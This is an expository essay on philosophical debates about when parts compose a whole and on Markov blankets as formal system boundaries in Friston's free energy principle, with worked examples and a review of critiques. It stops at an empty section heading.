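# Markov blankets and maximal integration as sharp boundaries for unified systems

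## When parts make a whole, and the argument that no restricted answer can work

Markov blankets and maximal integrated information are two formal criteria for where one system ends and another begins. The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets this way in the free energy principle, his theory of how things persist, and Giulio Tononi uses maximal integrated information this way in integrated information theory, his theory of consciousness. A cell, a brain, an ant colony and a group of cooperating computer programs all have parts that affect one another, and one can ask of each whether its parts make up a single thing. Philosophers have debated the general form of this question since the 1980s. Much of the debate concerns an argument meant to prove that no answer can be right if it says some collections form wholes and others don't.

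Mereology is the study of parts and wholes, and composition is the relation between some things and a whole that they make up. Under the definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition*, some things compose a whole when all of them are parts of it, no two of them overlap (share a part), and every part of the whole overlaps at least one of them. The ban on overlap prevents double counting. Pearls compose a necklace, and so do the atoms in the pearls, but the pearls and atoms together do not, because the atoms are already parts of the pearls.

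The central question is when two or more material objects compose a further object. Peter van Inwagen named this the special composition question in a 1987 article and then in his book *Material Beings* (1990), crediting H. Scott Hestevold with an earlier formulation. He called it "special" to distinguish it from the question of what composition itself is, which he said he did not know how to approach.

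### Never, always, sometimes

There are three kinds of answer to the question of when parts make a whole. Nihilists hold that composition never happens, so only simples, things without smaller parts, exist. Universalists hold that it always happens. Defenders of restricted composition hold that only some collections make up a whole. McQueen and Tsuchiya (2023), in *When do parts form wholes?*, illustrate the two extremes with a world of just two simples, where a nihilist counts two objects and a universalist counts three.

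Both extremes are strange. According to the nihilist, there are no tables, only simples arranged in the shape of a table. Van Inwagen, who agreed about lifeless things, argued that "there is a table in the room" can still pass as correct because it corresponds to a true statement about the simples. According to the universalist, the Eiffel Tower and the Great Pyramid together make up an object, and so do the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey, which David Lewis called a trout-turkey. Lewis replied that we ignore most objects in ordinary talk, much as someone who says that a mugger took all his money means all the money in his wallet.

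Restricted composition matches common sense, but the restriction is hard to state. If things compose a whole when they touch, then every handshake creates a new object, and water molecules do not exist, because the oxygen atom in each lies about 96 picometres from each hydrogen atom. Requiring that things be stuck together also has a counterexample. Van Inwagen imagined two people whose hands become paralysed and lock together as they shake, and nobody thinks that a third, larger object has appeared. Van Inwagen eventually restricted composition to living things, and Trenton Merricks restricts it to conscious ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers on the subject have given up on restricted composition, with universalism as the default and nihilism gaining ground.

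### The vagueness argument

Lewis gave the main argument against restricted answers in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). We readily recognise a whole when things contrast with their surroundings, lie close together, stick to one another and act jointly. Each of these comes in degrees, so any restriction that fitted our intuitions would be vague, and it would sometimes be vague whether things composed a whole. Lewis thought this impossible because he held that all vagueness lies in thought and language. The outback has no exact border because many tracts of land are candidates for the name and nobody has chosen among them. He argued that the words needed to say that something exists don't have several candidate meanings in this way.

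Theodore Sider rebuilt the argument in 1997 to close a gap. Lewis had assumed that if some collections lack a whole, there must be a rule that sorts them, and an opponent could deny that any statable rule exists. Sider, in *Four Dimensionalism*, therefore starts from cases. One case is the particles that now make up a living body. Another is the same body's molecules after cremation, scattered across the Milky Way. Between them he imagines a long, finite run of cases, each extremely similar to its neighbours in spacing, causal contact, unity of action and anything else that might matter. He calls this a continuous series. His three premises, which I give names here only for convenience of reference, are these:

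- The series premise: if some collections compose nothing, then a continuous series connects a case of composition to a case without it.
- The no-cut-off premise: no continuous series contains an abrupt cut-off, a pair of neighbours such that composition definitely occurs in one and definitely does not occur in the other.
- The no-borderline premise: in every case, composition either definitely occurs or definitely does not.

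Suppose restricted composition is true. Then, by the series premise, there is a run of cases with composition at one end and none at the other. Since no case in the run is borderline, the change must come between two neighbouring cases, but the no-cut-off premise rules that out. So composition always occurs.

Sider supports the no-cut-off premise by pointing out that, if there were a cut-off, certain particles would compose an object but would have composed nothing had one of them been 0.0000001 nanometres to the side. He accepts that exact cut-offs can be unproblematic in other cases, such as the predicate "exactly 3 nanometres apart".

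The no-borderline premise carries most of the weight, and Sider defends it by counting. Korman, in *The Argument from Vagueness*, a survey of the debate, uses the example of a hammer. Imagine a world that contains only a handle and a hammer head, with someone halfway through fastening them together. If it is vague whether they compose anything, it is vague whether the world contains two objects or three. But the claim that there are exactly two concrete objects can be written in the language of logic:

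∃x∃y (Cx & Cy & x≠y & ∀z(Cz → (z=x ∨ z=y)))

The sentence means that there is a concrete thing x and a different concrete thing y, and every concrete thing is one or the other. If it lacks a definite truth value, some symbol in it must be vague. The symbols are "and", "or", "if", "is identical to", "there is", "every" and "concrete". Sider defines "concrete" by a list of exclusions (not a set, not a number, and so on), and he finds no vagueness in the rest. He concedes that he has no substantive defence of the precision of logic. He therefore concludes only that anyone who accepts that precision must accept that composition always occurs.

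This is why Sider says that the argument is not "just another Sorites", the puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Most solutions to that puzzle allow borderline cases, piles that are neither definitely heaps nor definitely not heaps. The no-borderline premise rules out such cases for existence but allows them for classification. A collection of molecules may definitely compose something while it remains unsettled whether that something is a person.

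### Which premise to deny

Nihilists deny the series premise because they think composition never occurs, so no series can have a case of composition at one end. Sider replies that the nihilist's paraphrases, such as "simples arranged in the shape of a table", require that there be simples. If electrons and quarks have parts, and those parts have parts, and so on without end, there are no simples to arrange.

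Others, including van Inwagen, deny the no-borderline premise and accept that existence can be vague. Korman sides with van Inwagen at the end of his survey. Sider (2003), in *Against Vague Existence*, tries to show how odd this would be. On the usual account, a word is vague when it has several exact candidate meanings and nothing settles which one is meant. "Bald", for example, has a candidate for each number of hairs. To give "there is" two candidate meanings, one has to describe how they differ, and the natural description is that there is an object which one of them covers and the other misses. But whoever says this has already said that the disputed object exists. Loss, in *Against 'Against 'Against Vague Existence''*, attributes to Torza the reply that this shows existence to be precise only if the language in which we describe the meanings is itself precise about existence. The two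 sides seem close to deadlock here. *The Argument from Determinate Vagueness*, a paper for *Oxford Studies in Metaphysics*, contends that accepting vague existence does not save restricted composition anyway, because a revised argument needs only the weaker premise that existence is not vague in one specific way.

A different worry about the no-borderline premise matters more for boundaries. *Composition and Vagueness* (Merricks 2005) describes an atom that drifts slowly away from a woman named Alice. At some moment it is vague whether the atom is still part of her, and so it is vague whether she is composed of exactly the atoms she had before. Yet Alice definitely exists throughout. A thing can therefore definitely exist and still have a fuzzy edge, so the vagueness argument gives no reason to think that every real object has an exact border. The argument bears on cases like the half-made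 hammer, where no object definitely exists that the borderline parts might belong to.

The remaining option is to accept a cut-off. Epistemicists, who think that vague words have exact limits we cannot discover, already accept one for "heap" and "bald", and Sider grants that they may be content with one here. Ned Markosian also accepts cut-offs. He holds that composition is a brute fact, meaning that nothing explains why some things compose a whole and others do not. James Van Cleve's complaint about this view is fair. Common sense, the original motive for restricting composition, also holds that the Eiffel Tower's girders make a tower for a reason, such as how the builders joined them. Korman describes a less objectionable version, which John Hawthorne has defended without endorsing. If consciousness has no borderline cases, and only conscious beings are composite, then every series has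 a cut-off where consciousness begins, and consciousness explains it.

### Merricks's reply

Merricks also accepts a cut-off, and he argues for it by attacking Lewis and Sider's shared assumption that restricted composition would sometimes have to be vague. He agrees that Lewis's signs of unity are vague, but this makes composition vague only if things compose a whole exactly when the signs are present. People who believe in restricted composition seldom reason that way. Merricks believes that he exists and has parts because he is a human organism, and human organisms are not simples. He denies that all your atoms except one in your left arm compose anything, because they would then compose either a second thinker in your chair or a non-thinker that falls short of being a person by a single atom. Neither belief commits him to a view about which relations produce a whole.

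He answers Sider with the example of DHT, a hormone that causes baldness. We can line men up by their level of DHT, each with slightly more than the last. A man with a full head of hair may well stand next to a bald one, which isn't odd, because DHT is only one influence on hair. A cut-off looks odd only when the series follows whatever fixes the feature in question, as the number and spread of hairs fixes baldness. Hardly anyone claims to know what fixes composition, so Sider is not entitled to assume that whatever fixes it varies smoothly.

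Merricks's positive case starts by supposing that all composite objects whistle, that simples are silent, that the whistling does not come from the parts working together, and that it is never unclear whether something whistles. The cut-off in Sider's series would then be audible. Nobody believes that composites whistle, but Merricks argues that if restricted composition is true, some story with the same structure is also true. If a whole were nothing beyond its parts and their arrangement, someone who knew both would have no further question about whether the parts composed anything. So each composite must have some feature that does not reduce to its parts. His opponents reject vague existence, so they must accept that this feature is not vague, since its vagueness would make existence vague too. Merricks proposes that the feature is causal power, meaning that a composite causes something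 that its parts, acting together, do not.

Elizabeth Barnes (2007), in *Vagueness and arbitrariness*, objected that this begs the question. Anyone who shares Sider's sense that composition could not begin abruptly has the same reason to doubt that whistling could both belong to all composites and never be vague. Merricks (2007), in *Remarks on Vagueness and Arbitrariness*, replied by comparing a camel's back breaking with a person going bald. If we add straws to a camel's load one at a time, at some point its back breaks. We accept that a single straw made the difference because the break is a different kind of event from adding a straw, whereas going bald is just losing hairs.

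I think Merricks is right on the narrower point that a cut-off is tolerable where a new feature begins. But he infers that there is such a feature from restricted composition and his opponents' assumptions about vagueness, so a reader who doubts restricted composition has no separate reason to believe in the feature. He also offers no procedure for finding where it begins.

### What an exact criterion could add

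A cut-off can also be acceptable because something explains its position. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) gives the example of someone who owes ten dollars and could pay any amount from nothing to twenty. The possible payments vary continuously, but because he owes exactly ten dollars, he wrongs his creditor if he pays $9.99, does right if he pays $10.00, and does more than he has to if he pays $10.01.

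An exact formal criterion might do for composition what the debt does for the payment. McQueen and Tsuchiya observe that restrictions on composition face vagueness and counterexamples, and that the obvious way to remove vagueness creates another problem. If parts must lie "close enough", some cases will be borderline, but if they must lie within some exact distance, the figure will look arbitrary. They propose using integrated information. Some mathematical conditions have the advantage of drawing a line without anyone having to pick a number. A quantity either equals zero or it does not, and one set of parts may score higher than all its rivals. Even so, a tiny change can decide which set scores highest, and Sider's discomfort about the displaced particle returns unless someone explains why that quantity should matter to whether a whole exists.

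Universalists can use such a criterion too. They believe that any things together make up a whole, so they still need to say which wholes are unified systems, as a brain seems to be and a trout-turkey does not.

The debate suggests four tests for any proposed criterion:

1. Is it exact? A sharp boundary settles, for every candidate part, whether it is in or out. "Close enough" fails this test. A rule that a whole must fill a connected region of space passes it.
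2. Does it choose one boundary among overlapping ones? A privileged boundary is the one, among several available, that marks the real system. Universalism is perfectly exact, but it recognises every boundary and so privileges none.
3. Does something explain the choice, or does the criterion's author merely stipulate it? A limit of three nanometres is a stipulation. Markosian's brute facts leave the matter unexplained by design.
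4. Are its verdicts credible? The connected-region rule abolishes galaxies and, as Sider notes, every large object in a world that obeys classical physics. Intuition is a blunt instrument, and McQueen and Tsuchiya rightly say that no restriction will satisfy everyone's, so one odd verdict is a cost and seldom a refutation.

### A test case

Suppose five AI agents, programs that pursue tasks by taking actions such as reading and writing files, work on shared tasks as a small collective. One agent coordinates the other four. All five are copies of a single language model, a program trained to produce text, and they communicate through a shared file store. A human supervisor reads the store and can message the coordinator. How many systems are there? Perhaps there are five, one for each agent, or perhaps there is a single system that includes the store, with the supervisor either inside or outside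 it. If we treat the agents, the store and the supervisor as seven separate things, a universalist will find 120 further wholes among them, and a nihilist will find none. The case also yields a series of Sider's kind, in which the agents use the store every second, then every hour, then once a year, and then never.

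## What a Markov blanket is and how it marks a boundary

A Markov blanket marks the boundary between a thing and its surroundings. It is a set of variables that lies between those describing the thing and those describing the surroundings. Once we know the state of the blanket, the state of the surroundings gives us no more information about the thing. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s for use in reasoning about many uncertain quantities at once. Friston adopted it some 25 years later to describe what separates an organism from its environment.

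### Pearl's definition

Pearl defined Markov blankets for Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second variable depends directly on the first. No path of arrows leads back to its starting point. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y and Y is a child of X. The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children, and its children's other parents, or co-parents.

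Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, uses a network of five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Rain's Markov blanket contains the season (its parent), the wet pavement (its child) and the sprinkler (its co-parent), which leaves only slipperiness outside. If we know the season, whether the sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet, then learning that the pavement is slippery shouldn't change our estimate of whether it rained.

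The reason lies in how the network breaks up the joint probability of all five variables:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

The vertical bar means "given". To find the probability of rain given everything else, we need only the factors that contain rain, which are P(rain | season) and P(wet | rain, sprinkler). The other factors are the same whether or not it rained, so they cancel. Besides rain, the remaining two contain only the season, the sprinkler and the wet pavement. The same reasoning works for any variable in any Bayesian network, because a variable appears only in its own factor, alongside its parents, and in its children's factors, alongside the children and co-parents.

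The sprinkler belongs in the blanket of rain even though neither causes the other. This is because the sprinkler carries information about the rain once we know the pavement is wet. Suppose that in summer it rains on 30% of days, the sprinkler runs on 40% of days independently of the rain, and the pavement is wet exactly when it has rained or the sprinkler has run. The pavement is then wet on 58% of days, so the probability of rain given a wet pavement is 0.30/0.58, or about 52%. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability falls back to 30%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. If we learn that it was off, the probability rises to 100%.

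Some writers use "Markov blanket" for any set that screens a variable off and call the smallest such set the Markov boundary. If the set didn't have to be the smallest, the definition would be nearly uninformative, because all the other variables together always count as a blanket.

Every variable has a Markov blanket, and so does every group of variables. The blanket of slipperiness is the wet pavement alone, and the blanket of the wet pavement is rain, sprinkler and slipperiness. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues illustrate this in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* with a network of twenty nodes, where choosing a neighbouring node as the inside produces a different blanket. Pearl's definition therefore gives an exact boundary around whatever we have chosen as the inside, but it does not determine which variables belong inside.

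### Three variables and a zero

The same idea works without a diagram of arrows. Take three variables that jointly follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions), each with an average of zero. Call them *i* for inside, *b* for blanket and *o* for outside. A Gaussian distribution has a precision matrix, the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances. Suppose it is this:

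| | inside | blanket | outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| blanket | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| outside | 0 | −1 | 2 |

An entry off the diagonal measures how two variables are associated once we know the remaining one. The zero means that inside and outside have no such association. To see why, write out the probability density that the matrix defines:

p(i, b, o) ∝ exp(−(i² + 1.5b² + o² − ib − bo))

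The expression has no term that multiplies *i* by *o*, because the corresponding entry is zero. If we fix *b*, it splits into one factor that contains only *i* and another that contains only *o*, so *i* and *o* are conditionally independent given *b*: p(i, o | b) = p(i | b) × p(o | b). Given *b*, the inside and the outside each have an average of b/2 and a variance of 1/2.

Inside and outside are still correlated. Inverting the matrix gives each a variance of 5/8 and the pair a covariance of 1/8, so their correlation is 0.2. If we know only that the outside equals 1, our best guess for the inside moves from 0 to 0.2. If we know that the blanket equals 1, our best guess is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 whatever the outside is. The outside gives us information about the inside only through the blanket. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues,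 2022) notes that if two sets of states were independent, with no blanket needed, we would be describing two separate systems.

If we change the zero to −0.1, our best guess for the inside becomes (b + 0.1o)/2, so each extra unit of the outside moves it by 0.05. Even this small effect means that *b* no longer screens off the inside from the outside, so there is no blanket. The test therefore requires an exact zero, and researchers dispute whether real systems ever have one. The matrix also doesn't determine which side is the thing and which is its surroundings, because swapping the labels "inside" and "outside" leaves it unchanged.

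### Friston's four kinds of state

Friston wants to describe things that last, so he starts from systems that change over time. Many biological theories ask what things must do in order to exist. Friston and colleagues ask instead what things must do if they exist. They describe the world with an equation from statistical physics:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x is the state of the whole system, f(x) is its flow (the average direction and speed of change from that state), and ω is random noise. In general, the probability of each state changes over time, and the conditional independencies change too, so something defined by its blanket might exist only for an instant. Friston and colleagues therefore consider systems in a steady state, where the state keeps moving but the probability of each state stays fixed. For example, a healthy person's temperature goes up and down all day, but the share of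 time it spends at each value hardly changes. They also allow a second approach, which applies the test of conditional independence to whole histories of the system.

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, divides the states of such a system into four groups. Sensory and active states together form the blanket. The table gives his example of a cell and lists what may directly influence each group.

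| States | In a cell | May be influenced directly by |
|---|---|---|
| External | the surroundings | external, sensory, active |
| Sensory | the surface of the membrane | external, sensory, active |
| Active | filaments beneath the membrane | sensory, active, internal |
| Internal | the contents of the cell | sensory, active, internal |

Internal states do not directly influence external or sensory states, and external states do not directly influence internal or active states. The remaining influences form a loop in which the surroundings act on the membrane's surface, which acts on the contents, which act on the filaments, which act on the surroundings. Pearl's networks cannot contain loops, so applying his definition here requires a separate node for each variable at each moment.

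Sensory and active states are defined less consistently than the table suggests. Friston defines sensory states as those that external states influence, and active states as the rest of the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that other papers call the internal states' parents sensory and their children active, which leaves the co-parents unclassified. Pearl's pavement example shows the difference. If rain is the internal state, slipperiness is the only external one. It influences nothing, so by Friston's definition the season, the sprinkler and the wet pavement are all active states, even though the season affects the rain and the rain does not affect the season. By the other definition, the season is sensory, the wet pavement is active, and the sprinkler is neither.

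### How internal states come to look like beliefs

Noise tends to scatter a system across its possible states. If the probabilities stay fixed, something must oppose the scattering, and only the flow can do so. Friston and colleagues express this as follows, leaving aside a correction term:

f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x), where ℑ(x) = −ln p(x)

The quantity ℑ is surprisal, which is large for improbable states. The gradient ∇ℑ points in the direction in which surprisal rises most steeply, and Γ is the strength of the noise. The Γ term of the flow carries the system towards more probable states, while the Q term moves it among equally probable states. Friston compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path.

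When the system has a blanket, the flow of internal states depends only on internal and blanket states. Yet it climbs a probability that also depends on external states, as if the internal states had information about what is hidden behind the blanket. Friston explains this by pointing out that the internal flow is the same whatever the external states are doing, so it must equal its average over them, weighted by how probable each external state is given the blanket. The internal states therefore move in a way that reflects what is probably happening outside.

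The Gaussian example shows the same effect. For any blanket value b, the average inside and outside values are both b/2. Someone who knew only the average inside value for the current blanket state would therefore have the best available estimate of the outside, although nothing in the system has calculated an estimate.

Free energy is how Friston turns this correspondence into a statement about inference. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, write it in a form that, with Friston's letters, becomes:

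F(s, a, λ) = −ln p(s, a | m) + D[q(ψ | λ) ‖ p(ψ | s, a)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- s, a, λ and ψ are the sensory, active, internal and external states.
- m is the system in question, which Friston and his colleagues also treat as a model of its surroundings.
- −ln p(s, a | m) is the surprise, which is large when the blanket is in a state that is improbable for that system.
- p(ψ | s, a) is the probability of each external state, given the state of the blanket.
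- q(ψ | λ) is a probability distribution over external states that the theorist pairs with each internal state, as the belief which that state would represent.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) weighted by q. It measures how far the belief departs from the true probabilities, and it is zero if they match and positive otherwise.

Since D is never negative, free energy is never smaller than surprise. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that perception can reduce free energy by changing internal states so that q is closer to the true probabilities, and that action can reduce it by changing active states so that the blanket is in a more probable condition. Averaged over a long time, surprise equals entropy, a measure of how widely the states spread out. A system that keeps its free energy low therefore stays within a limited range of states, as a living body does.

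In the Gaussian case, *b* serves as both *s* and *a*. If we pair each average inside value μ with the belief that the outside follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1/2, the formula reduces to F = −ln p(b) + (μ − b/2)². When b = 1, the surprise is about 1.57. The free energy is about 1.82 at μ = 0 and falls to its minimum of about 1.57 at μ = 0.5, which is the average inside value when b = 1. The belief paired with that value is therefore correct.

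But we supplied that belief ourselves. Friston's proof depends on interpreting internal states as encoding beliefs, and he says only that they will "appear" to infer what is outside. The interpretation applies very widely, and Kirchhoff and colleagues acknowledge that it covers coupled pendulums. Friston and colleagues call the principle "(almost) tautological" and say that, as mathematics, it cannot be falsified. They think only a specific model of a specific system makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Researchers disagree about whether the blanket belongs to the system or only to someone's model of it.

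### Finding a blanket in a simulated soup

If we know which variables influence which, we can compute a blanket. Friston records the influences in a matrix A, whose entry in row j and column i is 1 if variable i influences variable j, and 0 otherwise. He then forms B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. When applied to a chosen set of variables, A picks out its children, Aᵀ its parents, and AᵀA the parents of its children. If the chosen variable is rain, A gives the wet pavement, Aᵀ gives the season, and AᵀA gives the sprinkler and rain itself. Removing rain leaves the blanket we found earlier.

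Friston applied this to a simulation he called a primordial soup, meant to show that blankets arise without anyone designing them. It contained 128 particles, each with a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" states that followed the Lorenz equations, a standard source of chaotic motion. The particles influenced one another's electrochemical states only within a distance of one unit. They repelled each other strongly at close range and attracted each other weakly when their electrochemical states were similar. Friction slowed them, and another force pulled them all towards the centre. Friston also chose a third of the particles at random and stopped them from influencing the others' electrochemical states.

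Friston ran the simulation for 2,048 seconds of simulated time and built the matrix A from the last 256 seconds, counting two particles as coupled if they had interacted at least once in that period. He then computed the principal eigenvector of B, which scores how strongly each particle belongs to the most interconnected cluster, and took the eight particles with the highest scores as the internal states. He used B to find their blanket and divided it into sensory and active particles. The internal particles lay close together, surrounded by the blanket, and the active particles supported the sensory ones from within. Friston likens this arrangement to a cell's skeleton and membrane.

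Friston then tested whether the inside carried information about the outside. He summarised the electrochemical activity of the internal particles and used it to predict the movement of each of the 82 external ones. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real link. He predicted five external particles better than any in the comparison, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.00052. The best-predicted particle was also the farthest away. This shows a statistical dependence across the blanket, but any loop of influence could produce one. Friston notes that the internal activity may cause the external movements as much as it predicts them.

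In a final set of runs, Friston stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours electrochemically. In each case the structure broke up within 512 seconds, while an undamaged soup kept its shape. This result is better evidence that the cluster is a unit of some kind, because its persistence depended on what its parts did.

Several choices shaped the boundary. Friston chose to have eight internal particles, and a different number would have given a different blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues ask why the matrix records only electrochemical influences when the particles also push and pull one another. Friston answers that both kinds of influence depend on distance, so one matrix covers both. That is not true of the one-third of particles whose electrochemical influence he had removed, because they still exerted forces on their neighbours. The particles were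 also densely packed and interacted only at short range, so it is not surprising that those around the cluster screened it off from the rest.

### Blankets that move

Friston's procedure assumes that the same particles make up the blanket throughout the period he analysed. He accepted that a candle flame therefore has no blanket, because gas molecules constantly stream through it. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, argue against requiring fixed membership because it excludes flames and travelling waves but allows any arbitrary stretch of an unburnt fuse to count as a thing. However, a system contains vastly more blankets if they may move. Even with fixed blankets, the number of candidates grows so fast with the number of components that searching them all soon becomes impractical.

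Beck and Ramstead respond by adding a principle of parsimony. Of all the ways to divide a system into objects, boundaries and environment, they prefer the one that gives the simplest accurate description of how the whole system behaves. They say this means stepping "outside of the logic of the FEP [free energy principle] itself".

Their algorithm takes as input a series of measurements on many small elements, such as the temperature at each point on a fuse, and a user-set limit on how many objects to look for. At each moment, it labels each element as part of the environment, an object's boundary or an object's interior. It also fits a few summary variables for each of these groups, and equations for how those variables change. Two constraints impose a blanket. The summary variables for interior and environment may affect each other only through those of the boundary, and an element may pass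 from environment to interior only by first becoming part of the boundary.

The fitting alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the summary variables, then updates the equations. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the highest evidence lower bound, a standard measure of how well a model accounts for data without needless complexity. This measure is negative free energy, so here the program explicitly minimises a free energy. The output is the equations for the summary variables and the set of labels. The labels are probabilities, so an element's status may remain uncertain.

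The new algorithm was tested on four simulated systems, including Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and the ball at the far end flies out. An earlier method that uses fixed blankets always found one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were moving. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the resting balls as the environment. The boundary consisted of colliding balls, so it was empty most of the time. The next most common solution made the resting balls the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Both solutions are reasonable, though they place the boundary differently.

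For the fuse, they trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames, giving it the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 points. In its best solutions, the flame is the object, the front and back of the burning zone form the boundary, and the burnt and unburnt fuse belong to the environment. When a flame went out, the object disappeared. In some runs the algorithm instead labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but those solutions scored lower. So a flame, which Friston used as an example of something without a blanket, does have one if the blanket is allowed to move.

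The third test used a single point moving on the Lorenz attractor, a path that loops around two centres, switching between them unpredictably. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other, and "boundary" in between. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading this as one object that changes its state. Nothing here has an inside or an outside in the ordinary sense, so the labels mean little on their own.

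The last system was a simulated cell, which forms when a disordered collection of particles settles into a nucleus surrounded by a membrane. Beck and Ramstead hoped that the algorithm would pick out the cell's parts. They allowed it up to eleven objects, and it used five, which they identify as the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. It separated the membrane from the nucleus, but it also counted each of them as two objects, at two stages of development.

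## Whether physical systems have exact Markov blankets

The earlier Gaussian example lost its blanket when the entry that joins inside and outside changed from 0 to −0.1. The altered precision matrix is this:

| | inside | blanket | outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside | 2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| blanket | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| outside | −0.1 | −1 | 2 |

Two measures show how strongly the two variables now depend on each other given the blanket. The partial correlation is the correlation that remains between them when the other variables are held fixed. In a Gaussian distribution, it equals minus the precision matrix entry that joins the two variables, divided by the square root of the product of their diagonal entries, which here gives 0.1/√(2 × 2) = 0.05. The conditional mutual information is the average amount that one variable tells us about the other when we already know the blanket. For two Gaussian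 variables with partial correlation r, it equals −½ ln(1 − r²), or about 0.00125 nats here. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats.

The leak is so small that a researcher would need about 3,100 independent observations for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Even so, anyone who wants to keep the blanket must decide how much leakage to allow. That choice would seldom arise if the leakage in real systems were usually exactly zero, and several mathematicians and physicists have examined whether it is.

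### Why separate wiring is not enough

Friston's 2013 argument started from which variables in a system directly influence which others. Later work, such as *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021), defines a blanket by conditional independence instead. The two approaches are not equivalent, as a simple case shows.

Suppose a fresh coin toss sets a blanket variable to 0 or 1 every second, and the inside and outside each copy the value the blanket had one second earlier. Neither influences the other, so the wiring is as Friston requires. But the inside and outside always match, and the blanket's present value gives no information about theirs. Even given that present value, the inside therefore determines the outside, and their conditional mutual information is 0.69 nats.

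Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that a system can lack a Markov blanket even when inside and outside have no direct influence on each other, and can have one even when they do. Their first system has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable, and every influence that Friston's scheme permits has a strength of −2/3. Inside and outside don't influence each other directly, but their entry in the precision matrix is −12/85, which gives a partial correlation of about 0.15. In the second system, inside and outside influence each other directly with a strength of about −0.08. This exactly cancels the association produced by the other influences, so inside and outside are independent given the blanket variables, but any other nearby strength would destroy the blanket.

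They also examined Friston's step from blankets to beliefs, in which each internal state encodes a belief about the outside. In one of their systems, the only influence between variables is that of the active state on the external state. Both blanket conditions hold. The best estimate of the external state is a quarter of the active state's value, but the internal state is unconnected noise, so no belief that depends on it alone could track the external state. Another system is a chain in which each variable influences only its neighbours. Its internal and active states move down a free energy, as the theory predicts, even if we pair every internal state with the same fixed belief, however wrong that belief is.

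Biehl and colleagues accept that this critique does not apply to newer versions of the theory, which associate the belief with the most probable internal state for a given blanket state, much as the Gaussian calculation of free energy did. But that state depends only on the blanket, so they find it unclear whether the internal states, rather than the blanket, encode anything.

### How often linear systems have blankets

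A pair of counterexamples leaves open whether failures are common. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, addressed this with linear systems, in which each variable drifts back towards its average while noise and fixed multiples of other variables push it about. If the influences are weak, one can write the precision matrix as a sum of successively smaller terms. With one variable of each kind, and noise and rates of return set to 1, the entry for outside and inside is approximately:

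−¼ × [C(s→ψ) × C(s→λ) + C(a→ψ) × C(a→λ)]

Here C(s→ψ) is the strength of the sensory state s's influence on the external state ψ. The other symbols follow the same pattern, with a for the active state and λ for the internal state. Each term is a product of at least two influences, so to a first approximation there is a blanket. The products appear because the same blanket variable drives both sides of the blanket. Each side retains some effect of that variable's earlier values, which its present value does not determine, as in the coin example.

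The size of the leak grows roughly with the square of the influences. Solving the equations exactly for systems wired like the first one of Biehl and colleagues gives these figures:

| Strength of every permitted influence | Partial correlation | Conditional mutual information (nats) | Observations needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 280,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0014 | 2,800 |
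| −2/3 | 0.15 | 0.012 | 340 |

Some weakly coupled systems avoid the leak, either because the two products happen to cancel or because influences run in a circle, from outside to sensory to internal to active states and back, so that no blanket variable drives both sides. When influences are stronger, even these arrangements generally fail unless every influence is symmetric, meaning that each variable affects another exactly as strongly as the other affects it. For example, a lizard would have to warm the sun as much as the sun warms the lizard. Aguilera and colleagues argue that living things depend on asymmetric exchanges with their surroundings, for instance to keep their insides different from their outsides.

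Symmetry also conflicts with Friston's own wiring, in which sensory states influence internal states but not the reverse. Biehl and colleagues found that one set of added assumptions, meant to make the theory's equations hold, leaves only a chain from external to sensory to active to internal states, so sensory states would influence internal states only through active ones.

Aguilera and colleagues also simulated systems in which the blanket conditions do hold, to test whether the average flows in Friston's account describe what a system does. They compared the actual course of the most probable external state with the course implied by the average flow. The implied course wandered off like a random walk, even when the noise was very small. So an exact blanket would not by itself show that a system behaves as the theory describes, though it could still mark a boundary.

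### The defenders' replies

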